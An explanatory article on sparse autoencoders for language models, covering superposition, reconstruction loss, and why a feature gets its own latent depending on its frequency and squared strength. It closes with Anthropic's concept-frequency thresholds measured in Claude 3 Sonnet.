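# Which features get their own latent in a sparse autoencoder, and the role of reconstruction error

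## Sparse autoencoders, features and dedicated latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, most often a language model. It expresses each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope these directions are easier to interpret than the network's own neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model.

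A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of latents. Some of the features that a network represents get their own latent, while others share latents or get none. Training minimises reconstruction error, the difference between the original activity and the sum that the autoencoder replaces it with, so whether a feature gets its own latent depends largely on how much error leaving it out would add.

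### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer with 512 neurons in a small language model, so each token produced a vector of 512 numbers. Such vectors are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in the model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

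The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit. A feature, meaning a property that the network represents (that the text is in French, say, or mentions a dog), corresponds on this view to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the direction need not line up with any one neuron. An activation vector $x$ is then approximately a weighted sum:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_N d_N$$

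Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is that feature's strength on the current token. Most strengths are zero on most tokens.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without holding more features than neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features at right angles in a layer of two neurons. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but rotating them back separates the features again without loss. Separation is harder when the number of features $N$ exceeds the number of dimensions $D$, because at most $D$ directions can be perpendicular to one another and some must therefore overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

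Overlap does little harm when features are rare. In the smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through, two features share a single dimension in opposite directions, so $x = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is independently present (1) on a share $p$ of inputs, its firing frequency, and absent (0) on the rest. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, recovers the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and give $x = 0$, the same as when neither is present. At a firing frequency of 1 percent, that happens on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

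Three features fit into a plane in much the same way, at angles of 120 degrees. If only one is present, its readout is exact and the other two readouts are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. If all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish this from an input with none of them.

These are toy cases, and it is still a hypothesis that they carry over to large language models. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they were fairly persuaded that features and superposition are a useful theory, but that it had not been tested much. They also thought it plausible that some features need several dimensions, rather than the one assumed in the simple picture.

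### From activation to reconstruction

If a layer does hold a sparse mixture of overlapping directions, the task is to recover both the directions and their strengths from unlabelled activations. An SAE attempts this with two matrices and two bias vectors. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, lightly adapted:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

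$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The SAE first subtracts a fixed vector, the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, from the activation. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each latent, or unit of the SAE's hidden layer, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. Each latent takes the dot product of its encoder row with the shifted activation and adds its own bias. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of the resulting numbers to zero, and a latent fires if its number stays above zero. In the second line, each latent that fires adds its column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in the original activation space, scaled by how strongly it fired. Adding the decoder bias back gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

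Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small on average over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activity of the latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The classic penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' strengths. Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of the latent's decoder column. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. Many SAEs add a third term to help dead latents, those that never fire on a large sample, become useful.

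Neither main term of the loss refers to features. Templeton and colleagues describe the loss as only a proxy for interpretability. A latent that matches a feature appears where the match happens to lower the loss.

An SAE's encoder is deliberately simple. Recovering a sparse mixture exactly is computationally intractable in general, and more sophisticated iterative methods exist. But Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods could extract features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles the operations inside a language model. The argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later work that took it up left open whether it holds empirically.

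SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and penalizes the sum of the positive ones. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, sets the rest to zero, and penalizes the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents per input (L0) but allows the number to vary between inputs.

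The L1 penalty is known to push every active latent below its proper value, because it penalizes activation strength. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect in a toy model by refitting the strengths while holding fixed which latents were active. The L1 strengths rose by 22.5 percent, while those of a TopK SAE barely changed. ReLU SAEs are still used for comparison. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and nested Matryoshka SAEs on language models up to Qwen3-8B. The SAEs have 16,384 or 65,536 latents, and the types that directly target a number of active latents are set to 80 or 160 per token. At the larger width, roughly one latent in 800 or one in 400 fires on a given token.

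### What counts as a dedicated latent

Researchers use "feature" in two senses. Anthropic's papers use it for the hidden units of the SAE, so an SAE with 34 million units has "34 million features". Shi and colleagues call these units "latents", because researchers are still trying to establish whether a given unit corresponds to anything in the network. In this stricter usage, a feature belongs to the studied network, whether or not any SAE has a latent for it. The network determines the dimension $D$ and the researcher chooses the width, but the number of features $N$ is unknown, and increasing the width does not reveal it. The Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, cautions that many of its latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

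A latent is dedicated to a feature if it fires when that feature is present, hardly fires otherwise, and adds the feature's direction to the reconstruction. Researchers can check this with two measurements.

The first compares directions using the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder column and the feature's direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In many dimensions, a high value is unlikely to arise by chance. The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso places 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, and the average feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

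The second kind of measure compares when the latent fires with when the feature is present. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Suppose a feature is present on 100 tokens and a latent fires on 60 tokens, including 54 of those 100. Its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.54. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.675, and is high only if both are high. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scores SAEs on synthetic data with one measure of each kind, since the decoder can hold the right directions while the encoder fires at the wrong times.

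A latent's match in direction and its recall can differ completely, as the single dimension with two opposite features shows. A latent whose encoder and decoder both point up matches the first feature perfectly. Many studies ignore the sign of the cosine, and by that standard the latent also matches the second feature perfectly, because that feature points down. But whenever the second feature is present alone, the ReLU receives a negative number and returns zero, so the latent's recall for that feature is zero.

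Bal found this pattern in a trained toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. All 22 matched some latent at an unsigned cosine of 0.90 or more. For 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE, and 17 in a degraded one, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. In some of these failures the latent pointed in the opposite direction to the feature, and a signed cosine would exclude those matches. Others occurred because TopK selection keeps only the $k$ largest values, and the latent was never among them when its feature was present. Accidental matches are also more likely in 8 dimensions than in a language model, so these rates should not apply there. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven matched a latent by direction, and one of those seven latents never fired when its concept was present, but seven matches are too few to estimate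 a rate.

Both measurements require the true feature directions and occurrences, which are known only for synthetic data. For a real language model, researchers use labelled text in place of the true occurrences, and the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, in place of the true direction. Studies also use different cut-offs and matching rules, so a claim that an SAE recovers some percentage of features means little unless it specifies which were used.

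### Why some features go without

Wider SAEs take more computing power, and Templeton and colleagues still found concepts without a matching latent in the widest one they trained. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, about 65 percent of the latents were dead, leaving about 12 million active. To look for a concept's latent, the researchers gave the model a prompt naming the concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model describe what each responds to. A human then judged whether a description singled out the concept. They found latents for only about 60 percent of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked.

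The borough search is good evidence that latents are missing, but only somewhat indirect evidence that features are, because a model that can name a borough may not give it a direction of its own in the middle layer. The comparison between widths helps because the two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart near the same place in the smallest one. Added width therefore brought in some concepts that had been absent, although other added latents only subdivided old ones.

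How many features remain to be found is a matter of judgement. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total, but thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" and that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training the model had taken. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the stronger claim that SAEs of language models are always narrower than the true number of features, and for this reason they recommend a width of 4,096 for their 16,384 synthetic features. No one can show that this is always true while the number of features is unknown, but it is sensible to assume that SAEs have too few latents.

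A feature without its own latent can still appear in the reconstruction. In a hypothetical example from Templeton and colleagues, an SAE has no latent for New York City but has one for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". When both fire, together they identify New York City, though neither is dedicated to it, since the first also fires on Los Angeles and the second on Albany. The sum of their decoder directions can still point partly along the network's direction for New York City, and only the part that the sum does not supply is left in the reconstruction error.

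## How much error a feature adds when it has no latent

A missing feature usually adds the most error when no other latent reconstructs any part of it, because its whole contribution to the activation then stays in the reconstruction error. The average size of that error over the training data depends on how often the feature occurs and how strong it is when it does. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses this to treat SAE training as an allocation problem, in which a fixed number of latents goes to whichever features lower the loss most.

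### The loss as a sum over features

The derivation assumes that the features' directions are all at right angles to each other, that each latent fires only when one particular feature is present, and that the latent's decoder column points along that feature's direction. Michaud and colleagues allow features to span several dimensions, but the basic rule needs only one dimension per feature.

Suppose a token contains two features, with strengths 3 and 4, and the SAE has a latent for neither. The two directions are perpendicular, so the error vector is the diagonal of a 3-by-4 rectangle. Its length is 5, and its square is 25, which is 9 + 16. A latent that reconstructs the second feature exactly removes the 16 and leaves the 9 as it was. The same holds for any number of perpendicular directions:

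$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2=\sum_i (f_i-\hat{f}_i)^2$$

Here $\hat{f}_i$ is the strength that the reconstruction supplies along the direction of feature $i$. An L0 or L1 penalty splits up in the same way, because every active latent belongs to exactly one feature. Averaging over all tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]=\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss it causes on the tokens where it is present. The numbers $n_i$ must add up to the SAE's width, $N$.

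This step does not require features to occur independently, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even if two features nearly always appear together. But when two features often occur together, a shared latent can give a lower loss than two separate ones, which breaks the assumption that each latent serves one feature.

### The cost of leaving a feature out

If feature $i$ has no latent, the reconstruction supplies nothing along its direction. The squared error on a token where it is present with strength $a_i$ is then $a_i^2$, and the average over all tokens is the feature's error contribution:

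$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$$

The average in this formula covers only tokens where the feature is present. The added error is proportional to the feature's frequency and to the square of its strength, so doubling the strength raises the error as much as quadrupling the frequency.

Variation in a feature's strength also increases the error it adds when it has no latent. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, each feature's strength is drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with negative values set to zero. If the mean is well above zero, the average squared strength is close to $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. A feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 therefore adds about 25 percent more error than one that always has strength 1.

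The formula needs a correction for the decoder bias, which adds the same vector to every reconstruction and so can supply a feature's average for free. For a feature of constant strength $a$, the best fixed amount to supply is $pa$. The reconstruction then falls short by $a-pa$ when the feature is present and overshoots by $pa$ when it is absent:

$$p(a-pa)^2+(1-p)(pa)^2=p(1-p)a^2$$

The bias lowers the error from a feature without a latent by 1 percent if the feature is present on 1 percent of tokens, and by half if it is present on half of them. A feature that is always on at one strength adds no error and needs no latent, because the bias reproduces it exactly. If an always-on feature varies in strength, the bias reproduces only its mean, and the variation remains as error.

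The correction is probably small for almost every feature that an SAE represents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that in SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 0.06 percent of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens. The simpler form $pa^2$ is therefore accurate enough for most purposes.

Both $p$ and $a$ depend on choices researchers make before training. The frequency $p$ is measured in the text used to train the SAE, and may differ from the feature's frequency in the language model's training data. The strength $a$ depends on how researchers scale the activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) rescales every activation vector to length 1, so a feature is weaker on a token with many other strong features. The paper also divides the reconstruction error by the error of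 always predicting the mean activation. On that scale, an SAE with no working latents has an error of 1, and each missing feature adds its share of the total variance.

An SAE can miss many rare features and still have a low total error. A feature of strength 1 that occurs once in a million tokens adds only 0.000001 to the average error, even if the SAE misses it every time. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) proposes a measure for synthetic data that computes the error separately for each feature and weights all features equally. When frequencies fell steeply from common to rare features, this measure correlated strongly with the stability of the learned dictionary, while the ordinary squared error, which training still minimises, did not.

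### What a latent saves

A latent reduces reconstruction error but, in most SAEs, also adds to the sparsity penalty. The gain from a latent is the loss without it minus the loss with it.

Under an L0 penalty, each firing costs a fixed amount $\lambda$. A latent that reconstructs its feature exactly replaces an error of $a^2$ with a charge of $\lambda$ whenever the feature is present, so its gain is

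$$p\,(a^2-\lambda)$$

provided that $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. If it does not, the loss is lower when the latent stays silent, and the gain is zero. Whether a latent is worth having at all thus depends only on the feature's strength. Frequency multiplies the gain, and it matters because latents are limited and features compete for them.

JumpReLU SAEs apply this comparison to individual tokens through each latent's threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that slightly raising a threshold increases the reconstruction error and lowers the penalty, because some activations that were just above it become zero. The threshold settles where these two effects balance. For a single perpendicular feature, that happens at a strength of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so if the feature varies in strength, its latent is active only on tokens where the feature is stronger than that.

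An L1 penalty charges for strength as well as for firing. If a latent supplies strength $z$ for a feature of strength $a$, the loss on that token is

$$(a-z)^2+\lambda z$$

This is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. The latent therefore reports a strength that is too low by $\lambda/2$, an effect called shrinkage. Substituting this value leaves a loss of $\lambda a-\lambda^2/4$, compared with $a^2$ when there is no latent, so the gain is

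$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the case $a=1$ and $\lambda=1$, where the SAE reconstructs 1/2 instead of 1.

Michaud and colleagues use a simpler formula, $p(1-\lambda)$, for the gain from a feature of strength 1 under either penalty. It assumes exact reconstruction, which is correct for L0 but ignores shrinkage under L1. At $\lambda=1$ their formula gives a gain of zero, but the shrunken latent under L1 still gains $p/4$. The two formulas nearly agree when $\lambda$ is small, and they rank features in the same order if all features are equally strong.

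Shrinkage appears in trained SAEs too. Gao and colleagues refitted the strengths of the active latents and found that the strengths tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. That rise is the evidence for shrinkage, because a better fit alone does not prove it. When Bal later repeated the test on a toy network, refitting reduced the squared error of the L1 SAE by 91.2 percent, but also that of the TopK SAE by 64.8 percent. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, refitting closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs, which suggests that the L1 penalty also leads to worse choices of latents or directions.

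The L1 formula predicts that every latent loses the same absolute amount, however often its feature occurs. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, only partly match this prediction. Researchers retrained the decoders without the penalty, kept the encoders fixed, and measured how much each latent's contribution grew. In the layer they examined most closely, weaker latents needed larger relative corrections, but the absolute correction was almost uncorrelated with strength, as the formula predicts. However, the absolute correction was larger for latents that fired more often, with a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of firing frequency, and the formula has no term that would explain this. If the pattern holds elsewhere, L1 training weakens frequent, weak features more than the formula implies.

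One remedy is to compute which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do this in the Gated SAE, applying the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that selects which latents fire. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary L1 SAEs for comparable reconstruction.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so a latent that fires for a feature of strength $a$ reduces the squared error by the full $a^2$. But it fires only if its value is among the $k$ largest on that token. If $k$ latents already fire, a new one must displace the weakest of them. When features are perpendicular and latents are exact, displacing a feature of strength $c$ makes the net reduction $a^2-c^2$. For example, suppose $k$ is 2 and the SAE already represents features of strengths 3 and 2 on some token. A latent for a third feature of strength 2.5 would reduce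 the error there by $6.25-4=2.25$, and a latent for one of strength 1 would not fire, so the error would stay the same. The term $c^2$ therefore has the same role as $\lambda$, except that it changes from token to token and is zero when fewer than $k$ latents already fire.

Gao and colleagues think that using exactly $k$ latents on every token is probably suboptimal. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that SAEs learn the wrong features when L0, the average number of active latents per token, is wrong. In its toy model, where the correct L0 is 11, the SAEs' decoder columns overlapped least when L0 was about 11.

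### Four features compared

This example uses four invented features, and its results are calculated rather than measured. The features are perpendicular, each has a constant strength, and $\lambda$ is 0.6 under both penalties.

| Feature | Frequency $p$ | Strength $a$ | Error contribution $pa^2$ | Gain under L0 | Gain under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0040 | 0.0049 |
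| B | 0.001 | 5 | 0.0250 | 0.0244 | 0.0221 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| D | 0.0001 | 8 | 0.0064 | 0.0063 | 0.0059 |

Without a penalty, latents go to B first, then to A, D and C. C comes last even though it is the most frequent of the four. B occurs a twentieth as often as C but is ten times as strong, so leaving B out adds five times as much error as leaving C out. An SAE with two latents has the least error, 0.0114, when it represents B and A. If it represented the two most frequent features, C and A, the error would be 0.0314.

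The L1 penalty moves D ahead of A because it subtracts 0.3 from every strength, which is 30 percent of A's strength but less than 4 percent of D's. D overtakes A at a $\lambda$ of about 0.44. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, C gets no latent even if the SAE has unused latents.

Under the L0 penalty, C already gets no latent at $\lambda = 0.6$, because its squared strength of 0.25 is less than the penalty for firing. The two penalties differ in strictness at the same $\lambda$, since L0 adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each firing and L1 adds it for each unit of strength. In a TopK SAE, whether C gets a latent would depend on the other features, because a latent for C could fire only on tokens where fewer than $k$ latents had larger values.

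### Dividing a limited number of latents

Under an L0 or L1 penalty, a one-dimensional feature that is either absent or present at a positive strength needs only one latent. The best allocation therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ features with the largest positive gains. If all features are equally strong, these are the $N$ most frequent ones.

With every strength set to 1, the remaining reconstruction error under an L0 penalty is the sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the $N$th. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with rank $i$ in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is positive. An integral approximates the sum:

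$$\sum_{i>N} p_i\;\propto\;\int_N^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di=\frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The error therefore falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an SAE needs four times as many latents to halve the error and a hundred times as many to cut it to a tenth. The full training loss levels off above zero because features with latents still add to the sparsity penalty. Only the loss above that level follows the power law.

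The value of $\alpha$ is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency and measured how steeply frequency fell between the 100th latent and the 10,000th. The exponents were −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. That does not fit their definition, in which frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so an exponent of −0.74 gives an $\alpha$ of −0.26.

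The share of error that comes from rare features depends heavily on how quickly frequency falls with rank $i$. For example, an SAE might represent the 10,000 most frequent of a million equally strong features. If frequency falls as $i^{-1.5}$ ($\alpha = 0.5$), the missing features account for less than 1 percent of the error that all million would cause without latents. If it falls as $i^{-0.74}$, they account for about 71 percent. With a slope that shallow, the frequencies of an endless list of features would add up to infinity, so either the list ends or the slope steepens further down.

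Neither slope is conclusive, because a latent's firing frequency need not equal the frequency of any feature. Michaud and colleagues list several ways the two can differ. For example, a general feature's latent may not fire when a more specific one does. They also take $\alpha$ from the rate at which language models improve with size, an approach they call highly speculative. Published values for that rate are 0.07 and 0.34. At 0.07, doubling an SAE's width would remove only about 5 percent of the remaining error.

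Gao and colleagues found that the error of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations falls as a power law in the number of latents, and that adding a constant to the formula substantially improves the fit. This agrees with the allocation rule but does not confirm it, because in Michaud and colleagues' model a power law can also arise when many latents divide up a few common features that need several dimensions.

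### Where the assumptions fail

In superposition some feature directions must overlap, so adding up the error from each missing feature separately gives at best an approximation of the total. If two missing features of strengths $a$ and $b$ occur together and their directions have cosine similarity $c$, their joint squared error is $a^2+b^2+2abc$. The error added by omitting one therefore depends on whether the other has a latent.

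Overlap also lets a latent for one feature reconstruct part of another. A latent at cosine similarity $c$ to a missing feature can remove at most a share $c^2$ of the squared error from that feature. This limit is about 2 percent at a similarity of 0.15, which is typical of nearest neighbours in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, and 81 percent at 0.9, which leaves little error for a separate latent to remove.

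Small overlaps with many features can still add up, and strong overlap can make training fail. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare an L1 SAE to the Lasso, a classical regression method with the same penalty. The Lasso reliably picks the right variables only if the inactive ones do not correlate too closely with the active ones. They argue that SAEs of language models necessarily violate this condition. In their tests with 1,024 synthetic directions in 256 dimensions, all the SAE types worked reasonably well when the directions were independent. In an extreme case, where the directions shared a large common component and had an expected similarity of about 0.9, more than 95 percent of the latents in TopK SAEs died at typical sparsity levels. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*,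 prove a weaker form of the frequency rule that does not require perpendicular directions. They show that dictionaries that are too small still recover the most common features, given a suitable sparsity level and some conditions on the data.

If a latent can serve several features, the gain from adding it can't always be assigned to a single feature. Two features that usually occur together may share a latent whose direction combines theirs, so one latent fires instead of two, which reduces an L0 penalty or frees a place under TopK. Conversely, a feature that needs several dimensions may get several latents, because a second or third can continue to lower the loss. The next latent may therefore lower the loss most by representing a common feature that already has one.

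The gain formulas also assume that the encoder detects each feature perfectly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues describe a latent whose input is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets these small positive values through as false firings. Lowering the encoder bias removes them but also lowers every correct strength, so the autoencoder can underestimate features even without an L1 penalty. A JumpReLU threshold can remove the false firings without lowering the correct strengths.

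False firings are a bigger problem for rare features. Feature D in the example occurs on one token in 10,000. If its latent also fires by mistake on one token in 10,000, its L0 penalty doubles, and the mistakes also add reconstruction error. The same number of mistakes would raise the penalty for C's latent by only half a percent.

The rule describes the best possible SAE, which training may not reach. A ReLU passes no gradient back when its input is negative, so a latent whose input is negative on every token stays dead under the main loss, even if using it for some feature would lower that loss. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7 percent in an SAE with 16 million latents by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and adding a loss term for dead latents.

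The training data also contains few examples of a rare feature. Gao and colleagues trained that SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which a feature with a frequency of one in ten million would occur about 4,000 times. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train an SAE until its error stopped improving grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of latents. At that rate, an SAE with ten times as many latents needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. If $k$ is fixed, its average latent therefore fires on less than half as many tokens during training. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, because the number of tokens that train each latent would otherwise approach zero.

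## How common a concept must be to get a latent

If features are about equally strong, only those above a certain frequency get latents under the allocation rule, and this threshold is lower in a wider SAE. Templeton and colleagues found such a threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet by comparing their three SAEs.

### The concept lists

The search for London boroughs showed that even the widest SAE lacks latents for some concepts that the model has learned. To see which concepts lack latents, the researchers listed 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity and that range from common to very rare in text.

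The procedure was the same as for the boroughs. A human judged the model's descriptions of the five strongest latents, and a description passed if its main point was the concept or some part of it. For the physicist Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would fail, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

This test can miss a latent that ranks sixth on the prompt or that the model describes badly. It can also pass a latent that isn't fully dedicated, because it doesn't measure how often the latent fires on the concept's other occurrences.

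The researchers then estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in a sample of text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency above which concepts tended to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

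### One over the number of alive latents

In each SAE, a concept became more than 50 percent likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive (not dead) latents. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the SAE widths and the rounded shares of dead latents.

| Latents | Dead share | Alive latents | One over alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
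| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens |

The widest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, so its frequency threshold is about 11 times lower. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided. The common curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so a concept's chance of having a latent rises gradually with its frequency.

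Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the $n$th most common item is proportional to $1/n$. If an SAE with $N$ alive latents represents the $N$ most common features, the threshold is the frequency of the $N$th most common feature, which is proportional to $1/N$.

With a different slope, the rescaled curves would be further apart. If frequency fell as $i^{-1.5}$, the slope implied by Michaud and colleagues' $\alpha$ of 0.5, the threshold would have dropped about 38-fold between the narrowest and the widest SAE, and the rescaled curves for those two SAEs would differ by a factor of 3.4. With the shallower slope of $i^{-0.74}$ that they measured in one SAE, the curves would differ by a factor of 1.9 in the other direction, which might be hard to notice because the curves overlap only approximately. The overlap is therefore stronger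 evidence against the steep slope than against the shallow one.

Zipf's law explains how the threshold changes with width, but not why it lies so close to $1/N$. Fewer than 300 latents fire on an average token in these SAEs. If the firing frequencies of 11.7 million latents followed Zipf's law and added up to 300, the rarest latent would fire about once in 660,000 tokens, far more often than a word at the threshold appears. One likely reason is that latents fire on more than the name of their concept. Many country latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, also fire where the text describes the country without naming it. The threshold is best read as a word frequency, which can be well below the firing frequency $p$ in the allocation rule.

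### A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues expect that an SAE would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many alive latents as their widest SAE had. If 65 percent of latents were still dead, the SAE would need about 2.9 billion latents in total.

The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the step to a billion alive latents is much larger than the 11-fold range the three SAEs cover. All three SAEs were also trained on one layer of one model. The estimate applies only to dedicated latents, and a narrower SAE might still identify the concept through broader ones, as in the New York City example.

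### What the word counts cannot show

Searching for a concept's name between two spaces gives a rough count of how often the concept appears. Templeton and colleagues note that the search includes other uses of a word such as "lead". It also misses names followed by a comma or full stop, and translations, which many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet also respond to. If the search undercounted every concept by the same factor, the threshold would shift but would depend on width in the same way. Errors that differ from word to word would make the curve less steep.

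The study did not measure feature strength, although the error a missing feature adds depends on the square of its strength. The similar thresholds suggest that typical strengths do not differ much between the four categories. But all four consist of names for concrete things, so the result may not carry over to features such as sarcasm or a bug in code, which a word search cannot count.

The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's training text, so a concept that is rare in one is rare in the other. A rare concept might lack a latent because the SAE had too few latents to include it, or because the model never learned a clear direction for it. Templeton and colleagues say they cannot tell how much the concept's frequency in each set of training text matters. If a concept has a latent in the widest SAE but not in the narrowest, as with the earthquake latents, the model evidently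 represents it and the narrow SAE missed it. For concepts that have no latent at any width, both explanations remain possible.

Keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text would better separate a concept's frequency in that text from its frequency in the model's training text. Peng and colleagues did this with two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in another, meaning a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs. Latents that fired often in both selections were more likely to have a counterpart. This suggests that frequency in the SAE's training text matters, although frequent latents also recur more reliably when the text stays the same.

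### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the concept-list test on a newer language model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three Qwen3 models, but the millions of features are spread over many SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They evaluated reconstruction, how well the language model works with reconstructed activations, and steering towards refusals, but did not compare latents with concept frequencies. If Anthropic's threshold held for these models, an SAE with 65,000 alive latents would have an even chance of representing a concept whose name occurred about once in 65,000 tokens. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) re-examines two other Anthropic claims on Llama 3.1 8B, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that researchers can use these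 features to steer a model.

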